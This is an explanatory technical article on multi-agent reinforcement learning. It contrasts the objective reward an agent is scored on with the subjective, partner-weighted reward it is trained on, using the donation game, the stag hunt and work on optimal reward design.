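# Objective and subjective reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what changes when agents count each other's outcomes

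## What are objective and subjective reward?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which two or more agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. After each action, the environment gives every agent a number, called its reward. Usually the learning algorithm tries to increase this number, and whoever evaluates the agent uses the same number to judge how well it has done. A designer can instead judge an agent by the payoff it gets from the environment, called its objective reward, but train it on a different quantity, called its subjective reward, which may also count what happens to the other agents.

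### Agents, policies and equilibria

An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. Its return is the total reward it collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) writes this as the expected sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its return. Much of this literature uses policy gradient algorithms, which estimate which small change to the policy would raise the return fastest, make that change, and repeat.

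The standard model for several agents acting at once is a Markov game. At each step, every agent picks an action and receives its own reward. The next state depends on the current state and all the actions, possibly with some randomness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that a Markov game with a single agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and one with a single state is the same game played repeatedly. The same work attributes the difficulty of the field to each agent having its own return, which depends on every agent's policy. There is no single number for all the agents to optimise, though Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal as finding optimal policies for two or more agents.

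Independent learning avoids the problem by having each agent run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as treating them as a source of "unmodeled 'noise'". The drawback is that each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that independent learners who converge to deterministic strategies have converged to a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be a poor one, because many games have several equilibria and some are worse for every agent than others.

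### Two games

The donation game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2, or defects, which changes neither payoff. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever agent 2 does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if agent 2 cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if agent 2 defects. The same holds for agent 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both agents would earn more from mutual cooperation. Games like this, in which each individual gains by defecting but the group would do better by cooperating, are social dilemmas.

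A selfish learner, whose subjective reward is its own objective reward, cannot avoid this in the single-round game. If agent 1 cooperates with probability x and agent 2 with probability y, agent 1's expected payoff is 2y − x. Agent 1 controls only x, and raising x lowers its payoff at the same rate whatever y is. Gradient learning therefore pushes x to 0, and y to 0 by the same reasoning.

This argument assumes that an agent cannot base its move on what its partner did earlier. If it can, cooperation may also become an equilibrium, because each agent can cooperate after its partner cooperates and defect after its partner defects. In the infinitely repeated game, mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) are both Nash equilibria. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) cites the pair as the famous example of how bad an equilibrium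 can be, since every agent earns less under mutual defection. Selfish learners seldom find the better equilibrium. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners in the repeated donation game with exactly the payoffs above. Each learner started with a random strategy that depended on the previous round, tried small random changes, and kept those that raised its own payoff. The vast majority of pairs ended in mutual defection, and about 6% reached mutual cooperation.

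Selfish learners strongly tend to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but whether they do depends on how they learn. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated populations of 2,500 selfish gradient learners with the same two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost. When every agent learned at the same rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When learning rates varied from agent to agent, it approached generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Slow learners were still reciprocating by the time the rest of the population had stopped forgiving, and this kept cooperation profitable. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two reinforcement learners in a prisoner's dilemma who end in high cooperation, low cooperation or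 full defection, depending on the parameters of the learning algorithm.

In the stag hunt, two agents can hunt a stag together for a reward of 2 each, or forage for a safe reward of 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −3.

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| **Agent 1 forages** | 1, −3 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, an agent gains nothing by defecting on a cooperative partner, because foraging while the other hunts yields 1 and joining the hunt yields 2. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed (exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it) and fear (mutual defection yields more than being the only cooperator). The donation game contains both motives, while the stag hunt contains only fear but still meets the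 paper's definition of a social dilemma. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both Nash equilibria, and both agents prefer joint hunting.

Which equilibrium selfish learners reach depends on where they start. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to hunt with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, while foraging is worth 1, so hunting is better only if p is above 0.8. If both agents start above that threshold, they will hunt, see each other hunt, and grow more confident that the other will keep hunting. They will forage if both start below it, and that confidence will fall. The set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction. If starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each agent, both agents start above 0.8 in 4% of cases and below it in 64%. In the remaining 32%, the outcome depends on the learning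 rule.

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, prove a bound for policy gradient learners that agrees with this count. For the payoffs above, the bound on the chance of reaching joint hunting from a random start is 36%. The true figure can be much lower. Suppose both agents take small gradient steps of equal size directly on their probabilities of hunting, x and y. The slope is 5y − 4 for agent 1 and 5x − 4 for agent 2, so the gap between x and y shrinks while their sum moves away from 1.6. Only pairs that start with x + y above 1.6 end up hunting, and these make up 8% of all starting points.

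Experiments support this. Tang and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on stag hunts in which the penalty for hunting alone ranged from −5 to −100. The agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as the penalty grew, though each setting had only ten runs. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the payoffs 2 and 1 from the table, varied the payoff for hunting alone, and also found that pairs of selfish agents did badly when the risk was high.

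### Training on one reward, scoring on another

Write r for an agent's objective reward, the entry in the payoff table. Peysakhovich and Lerer define the subjective reward of a prosocial agent as a weighted average of its own objective reward and its partner's:

U = (1 − α) · own + α · other

The number α is the social weight. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at α = 1 it ignores its own. A prosocial learner is any agent with α above 0.

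During training, the agents act, and the environment gives each of them its objective reward. The training program computes U for the prosocial agent from both rewards, and the learning algorithm updates that agent's policy as if U had come from the environment. This repeats many times. Once behaviour has settled, the experimenter scores the agent on r instead of U.

The natural baseline for the score is that of a selfish learner in the same position. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore train pairs under three conditions (both agents selfish, both prosocial, and only their own agent prosocial) and compare the payoffs. A designer who cares about r might still train an agent on U because learning from r alone can end in a poor equilibrium, as it usually does in both games above. Tang and colleagues separate training from scoring for the same reason, without particular concern for the partner's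 welfare. They train agents on randomly altered payoff tables and evaluate the resulting policies on the original one.

A subjective reward that depends on other agents' objective rewards is called an other-regarding preference, and the weighted average is only one kind. Hughes and colleagues start from the agent's own reward and subtract one penalty when the agent earns less than the others and another when it earns more. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) includes a purely benevolent version that keeps the agent's own reward at full strength and adds a multiple of the others' average outcome. Coefficients from such a formula can't be used directly as weights in the weighted average. In a two-player, one-step game, adding the partner's reward with a coefficient of 1 corresponds to α = 0.5, because only the ratio between the two weights affects which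 policy is best.

These terms vary between papers. Hughes and colleagues use "subjective reward" for the quantity in the learning update. They split it into an "extrinsic" part, which comes from the environment, and an "intrinsic" part, which expresses the social preference. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead uses "intrinsic" for the agent's own reward before it counts anyone else's, and calls the combined quantity the "effective" reward. Machine learning researchers routinely call whatever an algorithm maximises its "objective", which in this report is the subjective reward. In *Evolving useful delusions* (2014), the subjective side is an agent's internal representation of the game, which may differ from the real payoffs. A prosocial learner, however, can receive its own payoff accurately and still learn from a different sum.

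### Three scores for one outcome

Each outcome has at least three values for an agent: the agent's own objective reward, the group return (the sum or mean of all agents' objective rewards), and the agent's subjective reward. Suppose agent 1, with a social weight of 0.4, plays the donation game against a selfish agent 2. If agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, agent 1's objective reward is −1, and the group return, taken as a sum, is −1 + 2 = 1. Agent 1's subjective reward is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

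| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1's objective reward | Group return (sum) | Agent 1's subjective reward (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Cooperate, defect** | **−1** | **1** | **0.2** |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with mutual defection, this outcome gives agent 1 one point less and the pair one point more, while the subjective reward that the learning algorithm receives is slightly higher. Of the four outcomes, it ranks last by agent 1's own reward, tied for second by group return, and third by subjective reward.

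Subjective reward is also a poor measure of performance because it changes with α even when the outcome stays the same. If agent 1's social weight is raised to 0.9, the same outcome yields a subjective reward of 1.7, though neither agent's objective reward has increased. Comparing a selfish learner's U with a prosocial learner's U therefore doesn't show which of them did better in the game.

An agent's own reward is easily confused with the group return, because both consist of objective rewards and papers differ in which they report. McAvoy and colleagues, like Peysakhovich and Lerer, study how a preference affects the agent that has it, so they look at that agent's own payoff. Hughes and colleagues score their agents mainly on collective return, which shows whether a group cooperates but not which agents do worse as a result. Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive configurations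 often left one agent with almost nothing, and they report the lowest individual return alongside the total. Notation adds to the confusion, since *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses U for the undiscounted sum of everyone's rewards, which is a group return.

In the stag hunt, the distinction often makes no practical difference. When both agents settle on hunting together or both settle on foraging, each earns exactly half of the total, so a higher group return means a higher reward for both. In the donation game, the group return can rise without both agents earning more, so researchers also have to check each agent's own payoff.

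## Why let an agent learn from a reward other than the one it is judged by?

The practice of training an agent on one reward and scoring it on another has roots in economics, biology and single-agent reinforcement learning. Each field had to explain behaviour driven by something other than the payoff that decides success. Their explanations also bear on when a social reward could raise an agent's own objective reward.

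### Material payoffs and preferences in economics

People who play the prisoner's dilemma in experiments often cooperate, even when the experimenters remove anything that might encourage it. One explanation is that they care about more than the money on offer. Economists who study how such preferences could have arisen model each encounter as two games. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) defines the objective game by each player's material payoff for every combination of actions, and interprets this payoff as reproductive fitness. The subjective game has the same actions, but each player has its own utility function, which can assign any number to any outcome. Players choose the best response according to their utility functions and what they know about their opponents. Material payoffs don't affect this choice, but the kinds of player that earn the most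 become more common.

This is the indirect evolutionary approach, which economists have used since at least the early 1990s to study altruism, vengeance and fairness. In Tu and Juang's model, a player sees its opponents' preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is. Opponents can respond to a particular player's preference only if they can see it, so p affects which preferences survive.

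In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) treat a preference as a rule that turns any payoff table into a subjective one. Their altruistic type adds the partner's payoff to its own, which leads to the same choices as a social weight of 0.5. Their competitive type subtracts the partner's payoff. To a competitive player in the donation game, mutual cooperation is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as mutual defection, and exploiting a cooperator is worth 2 − (−1) = 3. Because the same rule applies to every game, a preference that does well in one game may do badly in another.

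### Fitness and felt reward in biology

Animals do not receive their fitness as a signal they can learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an animal learns instead from rewards generated inside its own body, for example by its dopamine system, and that evolution has shaped which events produce them. They therefore think the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment gives the agent its reward, is seriously misleading for animals. On their account, evolution adapts the reward function to what many environments have in common, while learning adapts the individual to its own environment.

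They tested this with a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares. Each animal had food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from one animal to the next. Eating stopped hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing. However, a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each function they simulated animals that learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. They then compared the fitness that the animals accumulated. The best reward function was this one:

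| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the animal is hungry, which is nearly always, thirst lowers its reward by an extra 0.04, although fitness does not depend directly on thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty of this kind. Fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04, and some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animal did not eat often enough.

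In another experiment, food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal slightly more reward while a box was half open. Animals with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, so they could take advantage of the food as soon as it appeared. Animals rewarded only for fitness had to start learning then.

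Both experiments measure an individual's own fitness, and neither involves other animals. The thirst penalty works because drinking water is a step toward getting food. A social reward could raise an agent's own objective reward in the same way only if the partner's payoff were linked to what the agent earns later.

### The optimal reward problem

In artificial agents, the designer takes the place of evolution. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, formally state the optimal reward problem, in which a designer chooses the reward that an agent will learn from. Let A be the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its limits, M the environment, R_O the objective reward function, and 𝓡 the set of reward functions the designer can choose from. An agent guided by reward function R produces a history h, the sequence of its observations and actions. Let U_O(h) be the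 average objective reward over that history. The optimal reward function is

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U_O(h)], where h comes from running A with reward R in M.

The designer lets the agent learn from each candidate R, scores the resulting behaviour with R_O, and keeps the candidate with the highest expected score. R affects the score only through the behaviour it produces. The best R depends on A as well as on M and R_O, so two agents with different limits may need different rewards for the same task.

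The social weight α fits this definition. If R_O is the agent's own payoff and 𝓡 contains the weighted averages for every α from 0 to 1, the solution is the weight that gives the agent the highest payoff. If R_O is the group return, the best weight may be different.

If R_O is one of the candidates, the optimal reward can't do worse than R_O, because the designer can always choose R_O. This guarantee covers only the best candidate, so a social weight picked by hand can easily lower the agent's objective reward. The guarantee also ignores the computation needed for the search, and Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively in their experiments. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a better reward function exists, and strong mitigation when a designer with a fixed amount of computation gains by using part of it to find one. They report strong mitigation in several small foraging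 tasks and in the board game Othello.

More recent work also trains agents on one reward and judges them by another. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses an inner loop to train the agent on an adjustable reward and an outer loop to adjust that reward so that the agent performs better on the designer's original one. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) trains agents on designed rewards but plots their progress on the original.

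Some changes to a reward do not change the agent's goal. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Summed with discounting along any path, these additions cancel except at the start and the end, so the best policies stay the same. Gupta and colleagues show that shaping does not change the expected update of a standard policy gradient algorithm either, though it can make the updates noisier. Adding a partner's reward can change the best policy because the added rewards do not cancel in this way. In the donation game, an agent with a social weight of 0.4 gets 0.2 more subjective reward from cooperating than from defecting, whatever its partner does. Cooperating therefore maximizes its subjective reward, while defecting still maximizes its objective reward in a single round.

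### When a different reward can help

An agent that is alone in its environment and has no limits gains nothing by learning from a reward other than its objective one. The objective reward already leads it to the policy with the highest expected objective return, so no other reward can lead it to a better policy. This argument assumes that the agent finds the best policy and that a policy gets the same objective return whatever reward produced it.

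Real agents fail the first assumption. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied a simulated bird in a small maze with three dead-end corridors. One worm lay at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The objective reward was 1 per worm. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it needed to plan eight steps to foresee a meal. If it planned less far ahead and was rewarded only for worms, it often saw no difference between its options and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current position, which made it search systematically. They looked for the best mix of worm reward and bonus at each planning depth. The bonus helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as planning two more steps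 ahead did. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird ignored rewards, or at depth 8 and above, where the objective reward already led to the best behaviour.

The effect was much larger when the bird could plan without limit but could not see a worm until it reached it, and could not remember where it had already looked. Rewarded only for worms, it ate about one per 100,000 steps, while random movement would have found about 600. With the best reward function it ate about 7,450, and a bird that kept track of where it had looked ate about 11,530. The best reward function weighted worms at 0.147 and the bonus for neglected actions at 0.989, although the bonus had no objective value. The researchers built this maze to expose the limits they were studying, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. They also tested acrobot, a standard problem in which an agent must swing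 up a two-part arm. A reward for the height of the arm's tip helped in all but the coarsest version of the agent.

An agent's limits also matter in games. Galeazzi and Franke consider players who cannot assign probabilities to their partner's actions and so guard against the worst case. Some judge outcomes by payoff and others by regret, which is the difference between the best payoff they could have got against the partner's actual move and the payoff they got. Take a stag hunt in which hunting together pays 10 each, hunting alone pays 0 and foraging pays 1. A player who judges by payoff forages, because the worst result is then 1 instead of 0. A player who judges by regret hunts, because hunting risks a regret of only 1, while foraging risks a regret of 9. Two players who judge by payoff therefore earn 1 each, while two who judge by regret earn 10 each, even though none of them cares about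 the other. Regret does not always favour hunting. In the previous section's stag hunt, where hunting alone pays −3, hunting risks a regret of 4 and foraging a regret of 1, so both kinds of player forage.

The second assumption can fail once other agents are present. If agent 1's partner, agent 2, has a fixed policy, it is part of the environment and the argument still holds. But if agent 2 adapts, giving agent 1 a different reward may change what agent 2 does, and agent 1 may, but need not, earn more as a result. In the stag hunt, an agent that always hunts gives a selfish partner a reason to learn to hunt, and once the partner does, both earn 2 instead of 1. In a single round of the donation game, always cooperating would not help, because a selfish partner does better by defecting whether or not agent 1 cooperates.

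If agent 2 reacts only to agent 1's actions, a selfish agent 1 with unlimited foresight would not need a different reward. It could predict how agent 2 will learn, and act exactly as a prosocial agent would for as long as that benefited it. A different reward helps here only because real learners lack such foresight. But if agent 2 can see agent 1's preferences and reacts to them directly, a different reward can help even an agent with unlimited foresight, because a selfish agent cannot imitate a preference that others can see it doesn't have. As Tu and Juang put it, observed preferences let players effectively make commitments.

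### Caring about a partner and misperceiving the game

A subjective reward can differ from the objective one because the agent counts something else as well or is wrong about its own payoffs. *Evolving useful delusions* models the second possibility. In its simulation, 500 agents each play a prisoner's dilemma with their three neighbours in a random network. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. When only one agent cooperates, the cooperator receives U and the defector receives V. The researchers compared a friendly world (U = −0.3, V = 1.3), where the benefit of cooperation to the partner is about 4.3 times its cost, with a competitive one (U = −0.9, V = 1.9), where it is about 2.1 times. The donation game has the same form, with U = −1, V = 2 and a ratio of 2.

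The agents never see these payoffs. Each is born with its own beliefs about U and V, which stay fixed for life and may be badly wrong. It also keeps two estimates, which start at one half and change with experience: p, the chance that a partner cooperates if the agent itself cooperates, and q, the chance that a partner cooperates if the agent defects. It chooses to cooperate if

p + (1 − p) · (believed U) > q · (believed V),

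and one time in ten it does the opposite of what it chose. After each round of play, a random 10% of the agents die. Their neighbours compete to fill the empty places with offspring, and the chance of success is proportional to the true payoffs earned in that round. Offspring inherit their parent's beliefs about U and V, with a 5% chance of a small change.

In the friendly world, most agents evolved to believe they were playing a game in which cooperation was the only rational choice. After 2,000 cycles, none saw the game as a prisoner's dilemma, while most agents in the competitive world correctly did. Cooperation was far more common in the friendly world, and the group earned more. The true payoffs also differed between the worlds, so we can't attribute the higher earnings to the false beliefs alone.

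If one agent in the friendly world suddenly saw the true payoffs, though, it could exploit its neighbours and earn more, at least in the short term. The false beliefs survive because offspring settle next to their parents, so cooperators mostly have cooperators as neighbours. Without this structure, cooperation would not emerge in this game. Established theory predicts cooperation on this network only if the benefit is more than three times the cost, which is not the case in the donation game. Agents with evolving beliefs about payoffs sustained some cooperation in games slightly more competitive than that.

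The researchers also let the agents evolve a bias in how they learned about their partners, called quasi-magical thinking. A biased agent treats what it would have done in its partner's place as extra evidence of what partners do. Suppose an agent has cooperated four times and defected four times, and its partners cooperated half the time in each case. An unbiased agent would estimate a 0.5 chance that a partner cooperates, both when the agent itself cooperates (p) and when it defects (q). A biased one would put p at 0.7 and q at 0.3, as if its own choice influenced its partner's. When the researchers let this bias evolve in agents who knew the true payoffs, it also produced cooperation in friendly worlds, but significantly less than false beliefs about payoffs did.

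In a single game, an agent that cares about others can behave identically to a selfish agent with false beliefs. Suppose an agent in the friendly world knows the true payoffs and has a social weight of 0.25. Cooperating alone is worth 0.75 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.1 to it, and defecting alone is worth 0.75 × 1.3 + 0.25 × (−0.3) = 0.9. It will make the same choices as a selfish agent that wrongly believes U is 0.1 and V is 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that their agents' beliefs could represent an emotional bias, such as a dislike of inequality, as well as mistakes.

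If cooperation stopped helping the partner but still lowered the agent's own payoff by 0.3, the caring agent would stop cooperating, while the deluded agent would continue because its beliefs about the payoffs are fixed at birth. Unlike the deluded agent, the caring agent also needs to know how its partner is doing. The simulation is good evidence that a distorted subjective reward can survive and support cooperation, but it does not test whether agents that track their partners' real payoffs would do as well.

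### Is the distinction empty?

An economist might object that an agent has only one reward. In the theory of revealed preference, utility is whatever a person's consistent choices maximise. On this view, someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma must prefer the outcome of cooperating, so their utilities differ from the payoffs the experimenter wrote down. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern supports this view. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) states it, any preferences that satisfy four conditions of rationality can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The economist can therefore always produce a utility function that a consistent agent maximises.

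The objection is correct, but it concerns only subjective reward. Objective reward is measured separately, for example as the number of offspring, the money an experimenter pays out or the designer's score, and is not inferred from the agent's choices. When an agent with a social weight of 0.4 cooperates with a defector in the donation game, the objector can say that it got the best utility available, but its objective reward is still −1. Whether agents that maximise one quantity end up with more of the other is an empirical question, and the answer can go either way. In the thirst experiment, a small penalty raised the animal's fitness, while too strong an incentive to drink lowered it.

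The objection is weaker still for artificial agents, because their designers program the subjective reward and don't have to deduce it from behaviour. Behaviour would be a poor guide anyway, since two selfish learners in the stag hunt can have identical rewards and end up hunting or foraging depending on where they started. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish a goal from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit. They argue that if behaviour defined the goal, an agent would have nothing to work out and would only have to carry out the policy that defined its goal.

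A more limited version of the objection comes from economics. Galeazzi and Franke quote Robson and Samuelson's verdict that the indirect evolutionary approach "leads to no new results" when nobody can observe preferences. In that case, opponents respond only to actions and selection works only on the resulting payoffs, so a theorist could study behaviour directly and leave preferences out. This argument has some force for a single fixed game, but Galeazzi and Franke answer it by considering many games at once. A preference produces different behaviour in different games, so selection on preferences is not the same as selection on a strategy for one game. They prove that, among players who guard against the worst case, regret is the only one of their four preference types that is evolutionarily stable across a broad class of two-action games, even though no player sees another's preferences.

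The terms can also cause confusion because Bowling and colleagues use "subjective" and "objective" differently. They call a goal subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. They call it objective if the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe more than the agent does and sends it the reward as a signal. In both cases they consider only one reward, with no separate one for scoring. Their labels can even be the reverse of those used for social rewards. A selfish agent that sees its own payoff after every round and learns from it has a subjective goal in their sense, though that payoff is its objective reward. A designer may instead want the agent to weigh both players' payoffs, and have the training program compute the weighted average from a partner's payoff that the agent cannot see. Bowling and colleagues would call that goal objective, though the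 average is the agent's subjective reward.

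## How does counting the other agent's reward change what is learned?

A social weight changes the sum of rewards an agent learns from, which can reverse which action it learns to prefer. The environment stays the same, and each combination of actions still earns the same objective rewards.

### The donation game with a social weight

In the donation game, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose both agents have a social weight of 0.5, so each learns from the average of the two payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and the average is also 1. If only one cooperates, the payoffs are −1 and 2, and both agents learn from 0.5. The subjective rewards are therefore:

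| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 now gets 0.5 more subjective reward by cooperating, whatever agent 2 does. Cooperation has therefore replaced defection as the dominant action, the game-theory term for an action that is best against everything the others might do. Two learners with this weight end up cooperating, and each earns an objective reward of 1 instead of the 0 that two selfish learners earn. If only agent 1 has the weight, agent 2 still learns from the original table and defects, so agent 1 earns an objective reward of −1.

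To find the smallest weight that works, write c for the cost of cooperating and b for the benefit to the partner. Switching from defection to cooperation changes the agent's own reward by −c and the partner's by +b, so it changes the subjective reward by αb − (1 − α)c. This is positive when

α > c/(b + c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Raising the benefit to 4 lowers it to 1/5. When the benefit is only slightly above the cost, the threshold is just under 1/2, so an agent with α = 0.5 cooperates whenever doing so raises the group return.

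A gradient learner reaches the same result. If agent 1 cooperates with probability x, raising x changes its expected subjective reward at a rate of 3α − 1, whatever its partner does. Learning therefore drives x to 1 when α is above 1/3 and to 0 when it is below. A learner with α = 0.3 still ends up defecting, but more slowly than a selfish one.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, the threshold can depend on the partner's action. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator only if α is above 0.4, but with a defector if α is above 0.2. If both agents have α = 0.3, each prefers to do the opposite of what the other does, and learning can settle with one cooperating and the other defecting. The group return is then 5, compared with 2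 under mutual defection, but the cooperator's own objective reward is 0 instead of 1.

### Other ways of writing the weight

Many papers write the subjective reward as own + θ·other. Dividing U by 1 − α gives this form, with θ = α/(1 − α), and preserves the ranking of outcomes for any α below 1. The condition for cooperation becomes θb > c, so cooperation in the donation game requires θ above 1/2. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives each reward its own weight, α·own + β·other, and presents this as the usual form in research on social value orientation, the psychologists' term for how people weigh their own outcomes against others'.

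Papers also use the letter α for different quantities. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) starts from (1 − α)·own + α·(everyone's total), before switching to logarithms of payoffs. The total includes the agent's own reward, so for two players this simplifies to own + α·other. This α is therefore the same as θ, and the donation game's threshold on this scale is 1/2.

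If θ can't exceed 1, the additive form can't describe an agent that puts its partner first. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020) illustrates why this matters with two cars, one of which wants to move into the other's lane. The car that goes first gets 1 and the one that yields gets 0, but both do badly if neither yields or both do. With θ below 1, each car prefers to go first, so their plans always clash. With the weighted average, a car whose α is above 0.5 prefers to yield, and the plans are compatible if the other car's α is below 0.5. If each car's α is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, half of all pairs still clash, because both cars try to go first or both try to yield.

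In both forms, "other" means the partner's objective reward. If two agents instead counted each other's subjective rewards, part of each agent's own reward would come back to it through its partner. Geary and Gouk calculate that when both agents have the same weight α, the partner's objective reward gets a share of α/(1 + α). A weight of 0.5 therefore gives a share of 1/3, which is the donation game's threshold, so the agents would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

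### The gradient in sequential games

In a game with many steps, an action can affect either agent's reward much later. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected discounted objective returns of agents 1 and 2, and let φ₁ be the parameters of agent 1's policy, such as the weights of a neural network. A return is a sum of rewards, so if the training program discounts both agents' rewards equally, agent 1's expected subjective return is (1 − α)J₁ + αJ₂. Its gradient has two parts:

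(1 − α) · ∇J₁ + α · ∇J₂, with both gradients taken with respect to φ₁.

The ∇J₁ term is the gradient a selfish learner would follow, scaled down. The ∇J₂ term measures how a change in agent 1's policy would affect agent 2's return. A selfish learner observes its own return after each action and makes that action more likely in proportion to the return. A prosocial learner estimates the whole gradient in the same way, using the weighted average of both returns. It needs agent 2's rewards, but not agent 2's policy.

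Suppose agent 1 loses 1 unit of reward by opening a gate, and ten steps later agent 2 walks through and collects 5 apples worth 1 each. A selfish agent learns to leave the gate shut. With γ = 0.9, the apples are worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.74 when agent 1 opens the gate. The threshold from the donation game applies with b = 1.74, so agent 1 learns to open the gate if α is above about 0.36. If agent 2 took twenty steps to reach the apples, α would have to exceed 0.62. Discounting therefore makes it harder for an agent to learn actions that benefit its partner much later, even if it counts those benefits.

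Agent 2's return also depends on its own random choices and on luck, which makes the gradient estimate noisier. If agent 1 has no effect on agent 2, the true ∇J₂ is zero, but estimates of it from a limited number of samples are not. In this case, if the two returns are equally noisy and independent, a weight of 0.5 halves the useful part of the gradient but reduces the noise by only about 30%, so agent 1 needs twice as many samples to learn equally reliably.

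Counting the partner's reward can make learning more or less noisy, depending on α. For a selfish learner in the donation game, switching its own action changes its reward by 1, while a switch by the partner changes it by 2. At α = 0.5, either switch changes the subjective reward by 0.5, so the partner's behaviour obscures the effect of the agent's own action less than it does for the selfish learner. At α = 0.4, the agent's switch changes the subjective reward by 0.2 and the partner's by 0.8, so the partner's behaviour obscures that effect more. Learning is hardest near the threshold, where the agent's weighted cost and its partner's weighted benefit almost cancel.

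Larger groups make the problem worse. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) approximates the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as a sum of equal parts, one from its own exploration and one from each other agent, so the variance grows in proportion to the size of the group. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game in which each agent has two actions. The chance that a single-sample estimate points in the right direction falls exponentially as agents join. The variance in this game also shrinks, so the true gradient must shrink faster than the noise.

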